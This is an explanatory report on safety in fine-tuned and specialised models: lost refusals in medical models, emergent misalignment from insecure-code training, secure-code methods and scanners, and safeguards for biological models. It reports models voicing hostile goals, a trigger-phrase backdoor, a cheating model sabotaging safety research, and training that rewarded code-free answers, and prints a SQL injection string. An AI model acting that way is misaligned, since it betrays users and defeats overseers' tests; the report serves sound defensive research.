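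Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, come closer to a before-and-after comparison. They asked 15 models 1,100 dangerous medical questions, about topics such as poisoning and overdose, and had a version of GPT-5 judge the answers. The judge counted an answer as unsafe if any part of it was unsafe, and as actionable if it gave concrete steps someone could follow to do harm.

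| Model | Further training | Unsafe answers | Actionable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| FuseChat-Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | General | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | Medical | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | Medical | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | Medical | 61.2% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 20.7% | 18.6% |
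| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B | Medical | 22.6% | 19.1% |

Li and colleagues present the jump from 1.6% to 61.2% as their clearest example of harm from fine-tuning. The jump measures a loss of safety only if UltraMedical's makers started from the Instruct version of Llama 3.1, which has safety training, rather than the base version, which has none. The medical model with "Instruct" in its name lost about three percentage points, roughly as much as the model given further general training. The two Aloe models ended up at almost the same rate, although the rates for the Llama and Qwen Instruct models differ widely. That would make sense if the training recipe mattered more than the starting model.

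The robotics benchmark ranks the models differently and shows no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe, but UltraMedical became consistently safer, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found for a model of that name. Medical training can therefore remove most of a model's safety or hardly any, depending on the training recipe and the safety test.

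### Narrow training with broad effects

A model that has lost its refusals complies with more user requests. Narrow training can also make a model behave harmfully without being asked.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 short programming exchanges in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, whom it would invite to a dinner party and what a bored user should try. On eight such questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, admired Nazi leaders and gave the bored user dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned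 model's rate was about 6%.

The researchers ran a control to test whether the flawed code itself caused the misalignment. They kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. A model trained on this version did not become misaligned. Because the code was the same in both versions, the misalignment must have come from what the original exchanges implied about the assistant, namely that it betrays users who trust it.

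Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. It differs from a loss of refusals, because their model still refused most openly harmful requests. A second model, which they had trained to accept such requests, was much less likely than the first to give hostile answers to innocent questions.

One explanation is that the training brings out a character already represented in the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning on models that reason before they answer. They compared the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, before and after training. Some patterns corresponding to a toxic character had grown stronger, and adjusting them by hand increased or reduced the misbehaviour. Owain Evans, a co-author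 of the original paper, calls this a knob for evil in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Evans adds that some models wrote in their reasoning that they needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

That explanation leaves open why the model doesn't simply learn to write bad code and behave normally otherwise. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, showed that such a narrow solution exists. To reach it they had to add a term to the training objective, which became

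loss on the bad examples + λ × divergence from the original model,

where the divergence measures how far the model's answers on other subjects have moved and λ sets how heavily that counts. Without the extra term, training settled on general misalignment. The general solution fits the bad examples better and survives small disturbances to the parameters more easily. Being bad at everything is, in effect, simpler to learn than being bad at one thing.

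Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to avoid this by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned in general. They also found that the misalignment varied across questions, and that a model's activations before the narrow training could predict its alignment scores afterwards. This fits the idea that the training amplifies existing tendencies.

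Learning to cheat on coding tasks, like training on insecure code, can make a model behave less safely elsewhere. Evans recounts that Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, then had it work on a real codebase for safety research, where it tried to sabotage the work. Developers commonly train agents to pass tests, so cheating is a more realistic cause of the problem than training on deliberately flawed programs.

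*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a research digest, lists three ways developers can suppress emergent misalignment, at least on the standard evaluation: mixing ordinary data into the narrow training set, training further on helpful and harmless answers, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that the user wants the bad behaviour, much as the teaching control did.

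### Re-testing and guarding a specialised model

A safety score applies to the version of the model that the testers examined. Further training changes the model's parameters, so the old score may be a poor guide to how safely the model now behaves. Llama 3.1, for example, fell from first place to last after further training. This is a good reason to test a model again after any specialised training, even on data that look harmless.

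Safety tests run after a model is trained in a new field should cover other fields too. The medical models that Han and colleagues examined also complied with requests about phishing and money laundering, and the hostile answers in the insecure-code experiment were not about code. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), on choosing training data that keep a medical model safe, measures ability on 5,000 health conversations and safety on 466 questions from patients. Measuring the two separately is sensible, but a model could do well on both and still help with fraud. Testers also need to include open-ended questions that don't obviously test safety, because an emergently misaligned model may refuse most harmful requests.

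Even a broad test can miss misalignment. The forum post *Emergent misalignment evident in activations at low…* describes models fine-tuned on varying proportions of bad medical advice. Their activations showed signs of misalignment when 5% of the data was bad, but the best behavioural tests detected it only when at least 50% was. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have missed the misalignment.

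It is less certain how far these findings apply to large commercial models. Every example in the original experiment contained a concealed flaw. In ordinary training data, the flaws in code are accidental, the code is mixed with much other material, and models learn from it before safety training instead of after. Most of the evidence on lost refusals concerns open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The concern is greatest when an organisation downloads a finished model, fine-tunes it on narrow data and does not repeat the safety training.

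These results are a reason for such an organisation to guard more than the field it trained the model for. A tool that checks a coding assistant's programs for flaws could have caught the insecure code in the 2025 experiment, but it would have let through the advice to the bored user. Likewise, a guard for medical advice would not be designed to stop a medical model from drafting a phishing email. A specialised model needs one safeguard for its own field and another for everything else people can ask it.

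## How are code models made safer, and how is their code checked?

Developers can apply code-specific safeguards when they collect a code-trained model's training data, when they train it, while it writes a program, and after the program is finished. At each stage, they can use tools that read or run code. Each tool misses some problems, and a model trained to satisfy only one of them may learn to write code that passes because it does nothing.

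### Filtering the training data

BigCode, an open research collaboration led by ServiceNow and Hugging Face, has the best-documented filters. It publishes The Stack, a collection of public source code that the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls the most influential resource for training code models. BigCode removes personal details and secrets before training because, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), deleting specific information from a trained model is still an unsolved problem.

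Secrets such as access keys are hard to find in code because they look like random strings of characters, and programs contain many harmless strings that look the same. BigCode first tried regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters. They caught 49% of the keys in its test files, but fewer than 4% of the strings they flagged were keys.

*StarCoder* (2023) instead describes a trained detector. BigCode paid 1,399 people to mark names, passwords, keys and other private items in 12,000 files, then fine-tuned a small language model to find such items. Keys were rare in these files, so the team had two other models label a further 18,000. It kept a suspected key or password only if a word such as "key" or "pwd" appeared shortly before it. The detector did much better on keys than the regular expressions did, but it still did worse on keys than on email addresses.

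| Item | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| Names | 86.5% | 97.4% |
| IP addresses | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| Passwords | 70.9% | 96.0% |
| Keys | 62.4% | 80.8% |
| Usernames | 52.2% | 74.8% |

The detector misses about one key in five. Nearly four in ten of the strings it flags as keys are something else, and replacing those with placeholders damages good training examples. BigCode left usernames unredacted because the detector did so poorly on them, and secret ID numbers because even the human annotators found only about half of them. To reduce false alarms, the team ignored any suspected key that didn't look random, so a key made of ordinary words would probably stay in the data.

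*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that BigCode scanned the second version of its collection with ClamAV, a virus scanner that compares files with signatures of known malware. The scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. That figure doesn't show how much malicious code remained, because a signature scanner can miss uncatalogued malware, and the team had switched off the signatures most prone to false alarms.

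Lozhkov and colleagues scanned source code, notebooks and GitHub discussions for malware, but not software documentation or Stack Overflow posts. In the ChatGPT case described earlier, scammers had advertised their fake APIs on sites of this kind, although a virus scanner might not have recognised the links.

To limit the copying of licensed code, the team excluded files with commercial licences and with copyleft licences, which require derived works to stay open. It kept files with no licence, whose owners never said that others could reuse them. Owners could opt out, and the team removed 22,066 files at the request of 91 users and organisations.

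None of these filters checks for vulnerable code. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) examines the collection for hidden vulnerabilities and licensing risks. Removing the vulnerabilities would require running a security scanner on hundreds of millions of files, and such scanners miss many flaws.

Other developers have reused BigCode's tools. *Granite Code Models* (2024) reports that IBM ran the same private-data detector and ClamAV on the data for its own code models, and removed files with too many abusive words. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) reports a search of the code in Dolma, an open training dataset. A manual check of a sample confirmed email addresses, phone numbers and secret keys.

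*Surprise Masking* (2026) uses a reference model's probabilities to choose what to mask, on the principle that a private value is hard to predict from the code around it. The method doesn't need a list of the forms that secrets can take, but it sometimes masks nearby code as well.

### Training a model to write secure code

Filters remove bad examples, but they don't teach a model what secure code looks like. SVEN, introduced in *Large Language Models for Code* (2023), adds a short learned prefix to each request to steer the model towards secure code, without changing the model's parameters. SafeCoder, from *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024), fine-tunes the model on pairs of secure and insecure programs, mixed with ordinary instructions.

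Both methods leave the model to work out for itself what distinguishes a secure program from an insecure one. Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, wanted to teach the rules explicitly. Their team, from the University of Illinois, won the defenders' side of a competition run by Amazon in which university teams attacked and protected code models. Training begins with an ordinary text-and-code model, Qwen2.5-32B, and relies throughout on four automatic checks:

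- CodeGuru, a static analyser from Amazon with 131 documented detectors for Python, looks for vulnerable code.
- A language model judges whether an answer would help someone carry out a cyberattack.
- A sandbox runs programs against tests to see whether they work.
- Another language-model judge looks for needless refusals of basic security questions.

The team needed requests that lead a model to write flawed code, so it worked backwards from flawed code. It collected 91,974 programs and kept the 7,288 in which CodeGuru confirmed a vulnerability. For rules with very few examples in public data, the team gave DeepSeek-R1 the rule's documentation and asked for code that violated it. The confirmed programs covered 90 types of weakness, compared with the 23 that *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) reports for SafeCoder's training set.

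DeepSeek-R1 then used each flawed program to write requests likely to produce a similar flaw. Some requests ask for a risky function by name. Others describe only what the program should do, or supply harmless code whose obvious next lines are insecure. The collection also includes 24,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, plus disguised versions of both the coding and cyberattack requests, for a total of more than 120,000.

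In the first stage of training, which Liu and colleagues call rule learning, a model receives a request together with general safety guidelines and the coding rules its answer is likely to break. For a request to load a file in YAML, a format often used for settings, the model is told to call `yaml.safe_load` instead of `yaml.load`. Kimi-K3's insecure import feature, described earlier, had a flaw of this kind. The model writes up to eight answers, each beginning with a safety analysis. If any pass the relevant checks, the researchers keep one and fine-tune the model on it with only a short reminder of the guidelines, so the model has to learn to recall the detailed rules itself.

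The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 143,000 requests, covering security, cyberattacks, ordinary programming and security questions. The model writes several answers to each request, and the checks give each answer a reward. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

(reward − average reward for that request) ÷ standard deviation of those rewards.

At first, an answer earned 1 if it passed every check and 0 otherwise. The model learned to answer security tasks without writing code, because an answer with no code always counts as secure. Liu and colleagues therefore changed the rewards for these tasks to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code, and 0 for insecure code. Suppose a model gives one answer of each kind. The average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the formula gives +0.93 for the secure program, half as much for the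 refusal (+0.46), and −1.39 for the insecure program.

When every answer to a request earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that request because the formula relies on differences between rewards. The team compensated by adjusting the size of each batch. If only half the requests in one batch had produced mixed rewards, the team put two requests in the next batch for every useful one it needed.

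A smaller experiment, with a 14-billion-parameter model, shows what each stage contributed. All the figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Starting model | SafeCoder | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code (CodeLMSec) | 39.6 | 97.9 | 54.7 | 98.4 |
| Code both secure and working (CWEval, Python) | 48.0 | 20.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Ordinary programming problems solved (HumanEval+) | 79.9 | 48.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
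| Harmless security requests answered (CyberSecEval) | 90.1 | 26.3 | 93.9 | 97.9 |
| Cyberattack requests handled safely (CyberSecEval) | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 96.2 |

Most of the improvement in security came from reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues report that it did not work without the rule learning, because the untrained model could not produce good safety reasoning to reinforce. SafeCoder almost matched the result on secure code, but the resulting model refused nearly three quarters of the harmless requests and lost much of its programming ability.

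The second row of the table shows PurpCode's weakest result. The share of secure code on CodeLMSec rose by 59 points, but the share of code that was both secure and working rose by only 4 on CWEval. The two tests use different tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the reward may explain part of the difference. On a security request, secure code earned the full reward whether or not it worked, and the model learned from separate requests to write working code.

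The full 32-billion-parameter model wrote secure code more often than the leading models of mid-2025. It scored 94.8% on CodeLMSec, against 67.6% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 64.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. On 1,000 conversations in which the competition's attackers had targeted an earlier PurpCode model, it gave secure answers 77.6% of the time, against 57.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. CodeGuru graded those conversations and had also been used to train PurpCode. The CodeLMSec result is better evidence because that benchmark uses a different analyser, GitHub's CodeQL.

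Nearly all of the models responded safely to almost every request for help with cyberattacks. PurpCode answered 92.7% of the harmless security requests, compared with 96.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. It was weaker against attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, resisting 87.8% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted 95.1%. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because PurpCode's reinforcement learning used only single requests.

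Secure-code training can also weaken refusals, just as medical training sometimes does. When the team applied another method, ProSec, to the 14-billion-parameter model, its code became more secure and it answered more harmless requests. But the share of cyberattack requests it handled safely fell from 99.1% to about 82%. PurpCode lowered that share by only 2.9 points, probably because its training data included cyberattack requests as well as coding tasks.

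### Steering the model while it writes

A developer can also leave a model's parameters unchanged and control decoding, the procedure that uses the model's probabilities to choose each token. In constrained decoding, the output must include certain phrases and avoid others. Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, applied this idea to security and built a benchmark called CodeGuard+ to test it.

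Their constraints are short. For example, a constraint can require the C function `snprintf`, which takes a length limit, and forbid `sprintf`, which can write past the end of a block of memory. Another is a template for checking that a position in a list exists before the program reads it.

The procedure keeps several unfinished versions of the program at once. At each step it extends them by drawing likely next tokens, skipping any that might lead to a forbidden phrase. It also creates versions extended with tokens from a required phrase. It then groups the versions by how much of the requirements they have met and keeps the most probable ones in each group. Without this grouping, it would drop versions containing an inserted phrase whenever the model gave the phrase a low probability.

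Fu and colleagues tested the method on 91 tasks covering 34 types of weakness. They also changed how such tests are scored. SVEN's evaluation had measured what share of the distinct programs that compiled were secure, without checking whether they did what the user had asked. In one example, a model with SVEN was asked to write code that checks whether a web address responds. It wrote only comments, which counted as secure because comments contain no vulnerabilities.

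The replacement measure, secure-pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is both secure and correct. If *s* of *n* generated programs pass both the security check and the unit tests, its value for one task is

1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a single attempt this is simply *s* ÷ *n*. Suppose a model writes ten different programs that all compile, and seven are secure but only three of those seven work. The older measure gives 70%, while secure-pass@1 gives 30%. With two attempts the figure is 1 − 21 ÷ 45, or 53%.

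SVEN's advantage was much smaller on the new measure, secure-pass@1. SVEN had raised the older security rate of a small code model, CodeGen, from 53.65% to 71.91%, but it raised secure-pass@1 only from 26.07% to 29.14%, because the steering made the programs more secure but less likely to work. Constrained decoding raised CodeGen's secure-pass@1 to 51.25%. All six open models in the main comparison beat unconstrained GPT-4 when they used constrained decoding.

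The comparison with GPT-4 favors constrained decoding, because whoever wrote the constraints knew the likely flaw in each task. Fu and colleagues say that an undergraduate security course is enough preparation for writing them, but a programmer who already knows which function is safe needs the help less. The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services restrict. Its score is well short of 100%, partly because a program can contain the right function name but use the function incorrectly.

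Other methods also need to be scored on function as well as security. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali (2026) trained a small model with rewards for both. Bandit, a security scanner for Python, found no problems in any of the model's output. But 40% of the programs were not valid Python, and the code passed at least one test for only 5% of the requests. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses a combined measure for this reason.

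### Scanning the finished code

Meta's CodeShield checks code for flaws after the model has written it and before anyone runs it, which is the last opportunity to catch them. Meta released CodeShield with Llama 3 and later made it part of LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source safeguards for agents. The set's other two parts look for jailbreaks in the input and for signs that someone has hijacked the agent (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, *LlamaFirewall*, 2025). Meta uses LlamaFirewall in its own products.

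CodeShield checks code in two passes to limit delays for users. According to Meta's *CodeShield* documentation, the first pass applies lightweight pattern rules and simple static analysis and takes less than a tenth of a second. Code that looks suspicious goes to a fuller static analysis, which takes about 0.3 seconds on average. In Meta's own use, the first pass settles about 90% of cases. If CodeShield finds a flaw, LlamaFirewall withholds the code until the agent fixes it and it passes review, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*.

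The tool covers eight programming languages and more than 50 types of weakness. Some of its rules are regular expressions, which match characters. Others use Semgrep, which matches the structure of a program, so they still work when spacing or variable names change.

The figures for CodeShield's accuracy come from an earlier version of its rules, the Insecure Code Detector. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes 189 rules for C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Rust, Python, Java and PHP. The researchers labelled 50 programs per language by hand and compared the labels with the detector's results. The detector had 96% precision and 79% recall, so it missed about one insecure program in five.

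Both figures probably overstate the detector's accuracy. Bhatt and colleagues built the test requests from insecure code that the detector itself had found, so the models' programs were likely to contain the kinds of flaw it has rules for. Precision also depends on how common flaws are. If 30% of the labelled programs were insecure, the rate the detector found across the whole benchmark, a precision of 96% implies a false positive rate of about 1.4%. The same detector's precision would be about 75% in code where only 5% of programs are insecure.

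In tests on ten agents, LlamaFirewall cut the share of hijacking attempts that succeeded from 17.6% to 1.7%. This is its best-known result, but it does not measure how well CodeShield finds flaws in code.

Other scanners have large gaps too. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that the free edition of Semgrep, run on four web plugins with known vulnerabilities, found none of the four, although it raised 19 other issues. A language model found three of them, at best in 63% of attempts. Better rules might have improved Semgrep's result, but someone has to write them first. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) warns against relying on one scanner, because CodeQL can miss flaws in generated code. It also reports that language models used as judges raise many false alarms, such as a logging problem in a program that didn't log anything.

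### One query, three checks

A single line of code shows how these checks differ. One of the tasks in CodeGuard+ asks for a web page that removes a user's email address from a mailing list. Suppose a model builds the database query by joining strings:

`query = "DELETE FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'"`

The variable `email` holds whatever the visitor typed. If the visitor enters `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address, the condition becomes `email = '' OR '1'='1'`. That condition is true for every row, so the database deletes every user. The secure version writes a question mark where the address belongs and passes the address separately, so the database can never read it as a command.

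A pattern rule might flag any line in which a plus sign follows a quoted database command. It would catch this line in milliseconds, even in an unfinished program. But it doesn't trace where `email` comes from, so it would also flag a query that joins in a fixed word from the program itself, which no visitor can change. And it would miss the same flaw if the model had used Python's other ways of inserting a value into a string, unless someone had written rules for those.

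A fuller static analyser parses the program, or works out its grammatical structure, and follows the data through it. It treats the visitor's input as untrusted and the database call as a place where untrusted text is dangerous, then looks for a path from the first to the second. It can find the flaw even when one function reads the address and another builds the query. However, it can fail to follow data through outside code that it cannot read. It can also raise a false alarm if the program already rejects invalid addresses with a check that the analyser doesn't recognise.

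For a dynamic test, the tester creates a small database with three users, calls the function with one user's address, and checks that it deletes only that user. The insecure version passes this test. CodeGuard+ deliberately limits its unit tests to this kind of check because they measure only whether the program works. The tester then restores the database and calls the function with `' OR '1'='1` as the address. If this deletes all three users, it confirms the vulnerability.

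However, dynamic testing covers only the inputs that the tester tries. Another well-known attack ends the query early and adds a second command to delete the whole table. Python's basic SQLite call accepts only one command at a time, so this attack produces an error. A tester who tried only this attack might wrongly conclude that the code was safe. Dynamic testing also needs a complete program and a safe place to run it.

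The table applies the three checks to variations on this code.

| What the model wrote | Simple pattern rule | Data-flow analysis | Running it with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor's text joined in on the same line | Flags it | Flags it | Deletes every user |
| Visitor's text inserted in another function | Probably misses it | Flags it if it can follow the data | Deletes every user |
| Only a fixed word joined in | False alarm | No alarm | The visitor's text has no effect |
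| Question mark, with the address passed separately | No alarm | No alarm | Deletes nobody |
| Only comments | No alarm | No alarm | Deletes nobody, but fails the ordinary test |

### Why prose has no close counterpart

These checks work because a programming language has exact rules. A parser can find every database call in a program, and two parsers for the same language should find the same calls. Parsing an English sentence, however, doesn't reveal whether it is harmful. The same sentence, "Take two more tablets", may be good advice for one patient and dangerous for another.

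Testers can also observe the effects of code safely and repeatedly. In the example, they can quickly restore the database after each attack and try again. Medical advice takes effect only when a person follows it, so an equivalent experiment would mean giving patients bad advice and seeing whether it harmed them. Legal opinions have no unit test because lawyers can disagree about the right answer. The nearest equivalents for prose are checking a claim against a reliable source or a dose against a reference table. Both require something to interpret the text first, and a guard model can misinterpret it.

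In PurpCode, Liu and colleagues could use a static analyser to look for vulnerabilities and a sandbox to test whether programs worked, but they had to use language models to judge whether an answer helped an attacker or a refusal was unnecessary.

The division also limits what the tools can do about malicious code. A sandbox can show that a script encrypts files, but not whether their owner wanted them encrypted.

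## How are models trained on biological data safeguarded?

Biological models help show whether fields other than programming need their own safeguards. A program can be run in a sandbox to see what it does, but nobody can safely test a dangerous genome. Developers of biological models have therefore relied mainly on excluding some material from the training data. Governments have focused on a later step, the manufacture of DNA.

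### What biological models take in and put out

A genome model reads and writes DNA as a string of four letters, A, C, G and T, one for each kind of nucleotide. Given the start of a gene, the genome model Evo 2 continues the sequence, much as a text-trained model continues a sentence. It can also calculate how probable an existing sequence is. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, the preprint that introduced the model, reports that mutations that sharply lower this probability also tend to damage the gene's function. The model can therefore help doctors judge whether a patient's mutation is likely to cause disease.

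*Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that protein models learn only from the 2% or so of human DNA that encodes proteins, while genome models also learn from the rest. ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, represents each protein as a sequence of chemical units called amino acids, a three-dimensional shape, and keywords for its function. During training, the model learns to fill in hidden parts of all three. A user can then supply a fragment of a shape, for example, and ask for a whole protein that contains it.

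EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* describes a designed green fluorescent protein, the kind that makes some jellyfish glow. It works about as well as many natural ones, although its sequence is only 58% similar to that of the closest known fluorescent protein. *Large genome models used to design new viruses* reports that genome models can now design on a larger scale and have written the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, all closely related to an existing virus.

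A guard model that reads prose cannot judge such output, because the danger of a DNA sequence depends on what the molecule does inside a living thing. Changing a single letter may alter that function substantially, and sequences that look unalike may share the same function. Guards for medical advice and the biology classifiers on general chatbots avoid this problem because they read prose, but they would not help if a user typed only DNA into a genome model.

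A guard for biological sequences would have to be trained on them. That may be feasible, since Brixi and colleagues found patterns in Evo 2's activations that correspond to recognisable features of genomes, such as the boundaries between sections of a gene. But Arc Institute published Evo 2's parameters, so users could leave such a guard out.

### Leaving viruses out of Evo 2 and ESM3

Arc Institute excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals, plants and fungi) from its training data, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. Genetic databases usually record which organism a sequence came from, so the team could make this selection without judging how dangerous each sequence was.

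To check the effect, Brixi and colleagues measured perplexity, which describes how badly a model predicts a sequence:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each letter that actually came next. A model that always gives the right letter a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2. One that gives all four letters 25% has a perplexity of 4, which is no better than guessing. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the excluded viruses, so it had learned little about how their genomes are put together.

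The team also compared Evo 2's scores with laboratory measurements of how well a protein works after each of many mutations. The scores correlated with the measurements for bacterial and human proteins, but not for proteins from viruses that infect humans. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that the model produced only random DNA when users prompted it to write the genomes of such viruses.

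EvolutionaryScale excluded some biological data from ESM3-open, a version of ESM3 that anyone can download. It has 1.4 billion parameters, compared with 98 billion in the largest version. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes function. These steps removed about 10.6 million sequences, well under 1% of the collection, and 14% of the keywords.

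The company then trained a second model of the same size without the filter for a fairer comparison. For viral proteins, the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory results was 0.28 without the filter and 0.17 with it. The lower figure is about what a simple table of common amino-acid substitutions achieves. For other proteins, the correlation fell only from 0.46 to 0.45. Even the unfiltered model did worse on viral proteins than on others, so the exclusion may not explain all of the gap that Brixi and colleagues found in Evo 2. The filter made only a small difference to how well ESM3-open predicted the shapes of viral proteins, so a loss in one ability does not reliably predict a loss in another.

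Legitimate researchers lose the same abilities. Scientists used earlier ESM models to improve antibodies against the virus that causes COVID-19. BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted one to spot risky new variants, and it flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. A model with almost no information about viruses is a poor starting point for such work. Arc Institute also excludes viruses that attack crops, so the precaution limits plant scientists too, though it is meant mainly to protect people.

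Later tests, including those in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), suggest that excluding data is not enough by itself to secure a model whose parameters are public.

### Filtering biology out of a text model

Dangerous text about biology isn't labelled as such, and one article may describe a disease, its history, its treatment and a risky experiment. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a filter could still keep a text-trained model from learning about biological threats. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

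The filter has two steps. The first checks each training document against a list of terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous topics. If a document contains two or more of these terms, a small language model then estimates whether it really covers the unwanted subject. The researchers trained this classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. More than 90% of documents need only the first step, and running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the main model.

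O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they used the list alone and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more specialised material. For another version, they added the classifier in the final phase. It cleared nearly half of the documents the list had flagged, which reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96%. If the classifier was right about those documents, the list alone removed almost as many harmless documents as hazardous ones. The filter for ESM3-open, which worked on sequences, did not need to discard so much harmless data.

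The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons. The questions themselves are harmless. A model can score 46% without the relevant knowledge by always choosing the longest answer, compared with about 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also built a harder test in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The researchers instead compare the probability the model gives to each choice.

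The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice test, but circuit breaking lowered the scores further. Circuit breaking is extra training that disrupts how a finished model processes harmful material. The filtered models did not appear to get worse at subjects outside biology, and tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading found only minor effects. Any real loss is likely to be in ordinary biology, which shares vocabulary with the discarded documents.

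Filtering's advantage was clearest when the researchers trained the models further. They tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and the filtered models still resisted relearning it. Other researchers have undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia text quickly weakened circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models.

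Refusals often held up less well in the medical and cybersecurity models described earlier. A model that stops refusing still has the knowledge its refusals blocked, but there is much less of it if the training data was filtered. Organisations that download a model and fine-tune it on their own records benefit from a safeguard that survives harmless retraining, even if no attacker is involved.

Filtering fails to protect a model when someone supplies the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstracts. The filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract, but much worse after circuit breaking was added. The two methods therefore complement each other, although no combination withstood every attack the team tried.

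How much this matters depends on who supplies the documents. A person who can find the right paper can read it without a model, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, so the model may add little. An agent that searches the web by itself is more worrying, because the user doesn't have to know what to look for. A company that keeps its model's parameters private could make use of the same weakness by storing sensitive papers in a separate database and letting the model consult them only for trusted users.

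The team also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, hoping this would work better than teaching them nothing. This had no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

All these models were small by current standards, and the team stopped training once the unfiltered one could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions. A much stronger model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

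### Screening orders for DNA

A DNA sequence has no biological effect until someone makes the molecule. Many laboratories order their DNA from specialist manufacturers, which can check an order before filling it. The check works the same way whether the sequence came from Evo 2, another model or a textbook.

The manufacturer's software compares a DNA order with known sequences. If the closest match belongs to a harmful pathogen, the company's experts review the order, according to IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*. US government guidance from 2010 recommended that companies also check who the customer is and follow up on anything suspicious. The sequence alone cannot show whether an order that looks alarming is a routine one from a vaccine laboratory.

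Screening tools that compare a protein's sequence with known dangerous ones can miss unfamiliar threats. AI models can produce working proteins that differ greatly from natural ones, as ESM3 did with a fluorescent protein. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four screening tools on AI-altered versions of dangerous proteins, which all four had recently been updated to handle. Two reliably recognised even short fragments, and further upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz takes this as evidence that the tools work, but still urges developing methods that don't depend on comparing sequences.

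One proposal is to mark proteins when AI models design them. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, an early demonstration from Google DeepMind that adds a detectable watermark to a protein while preserving its function. A watermark would help a manufacturer only if the designer had used a model that adds one.

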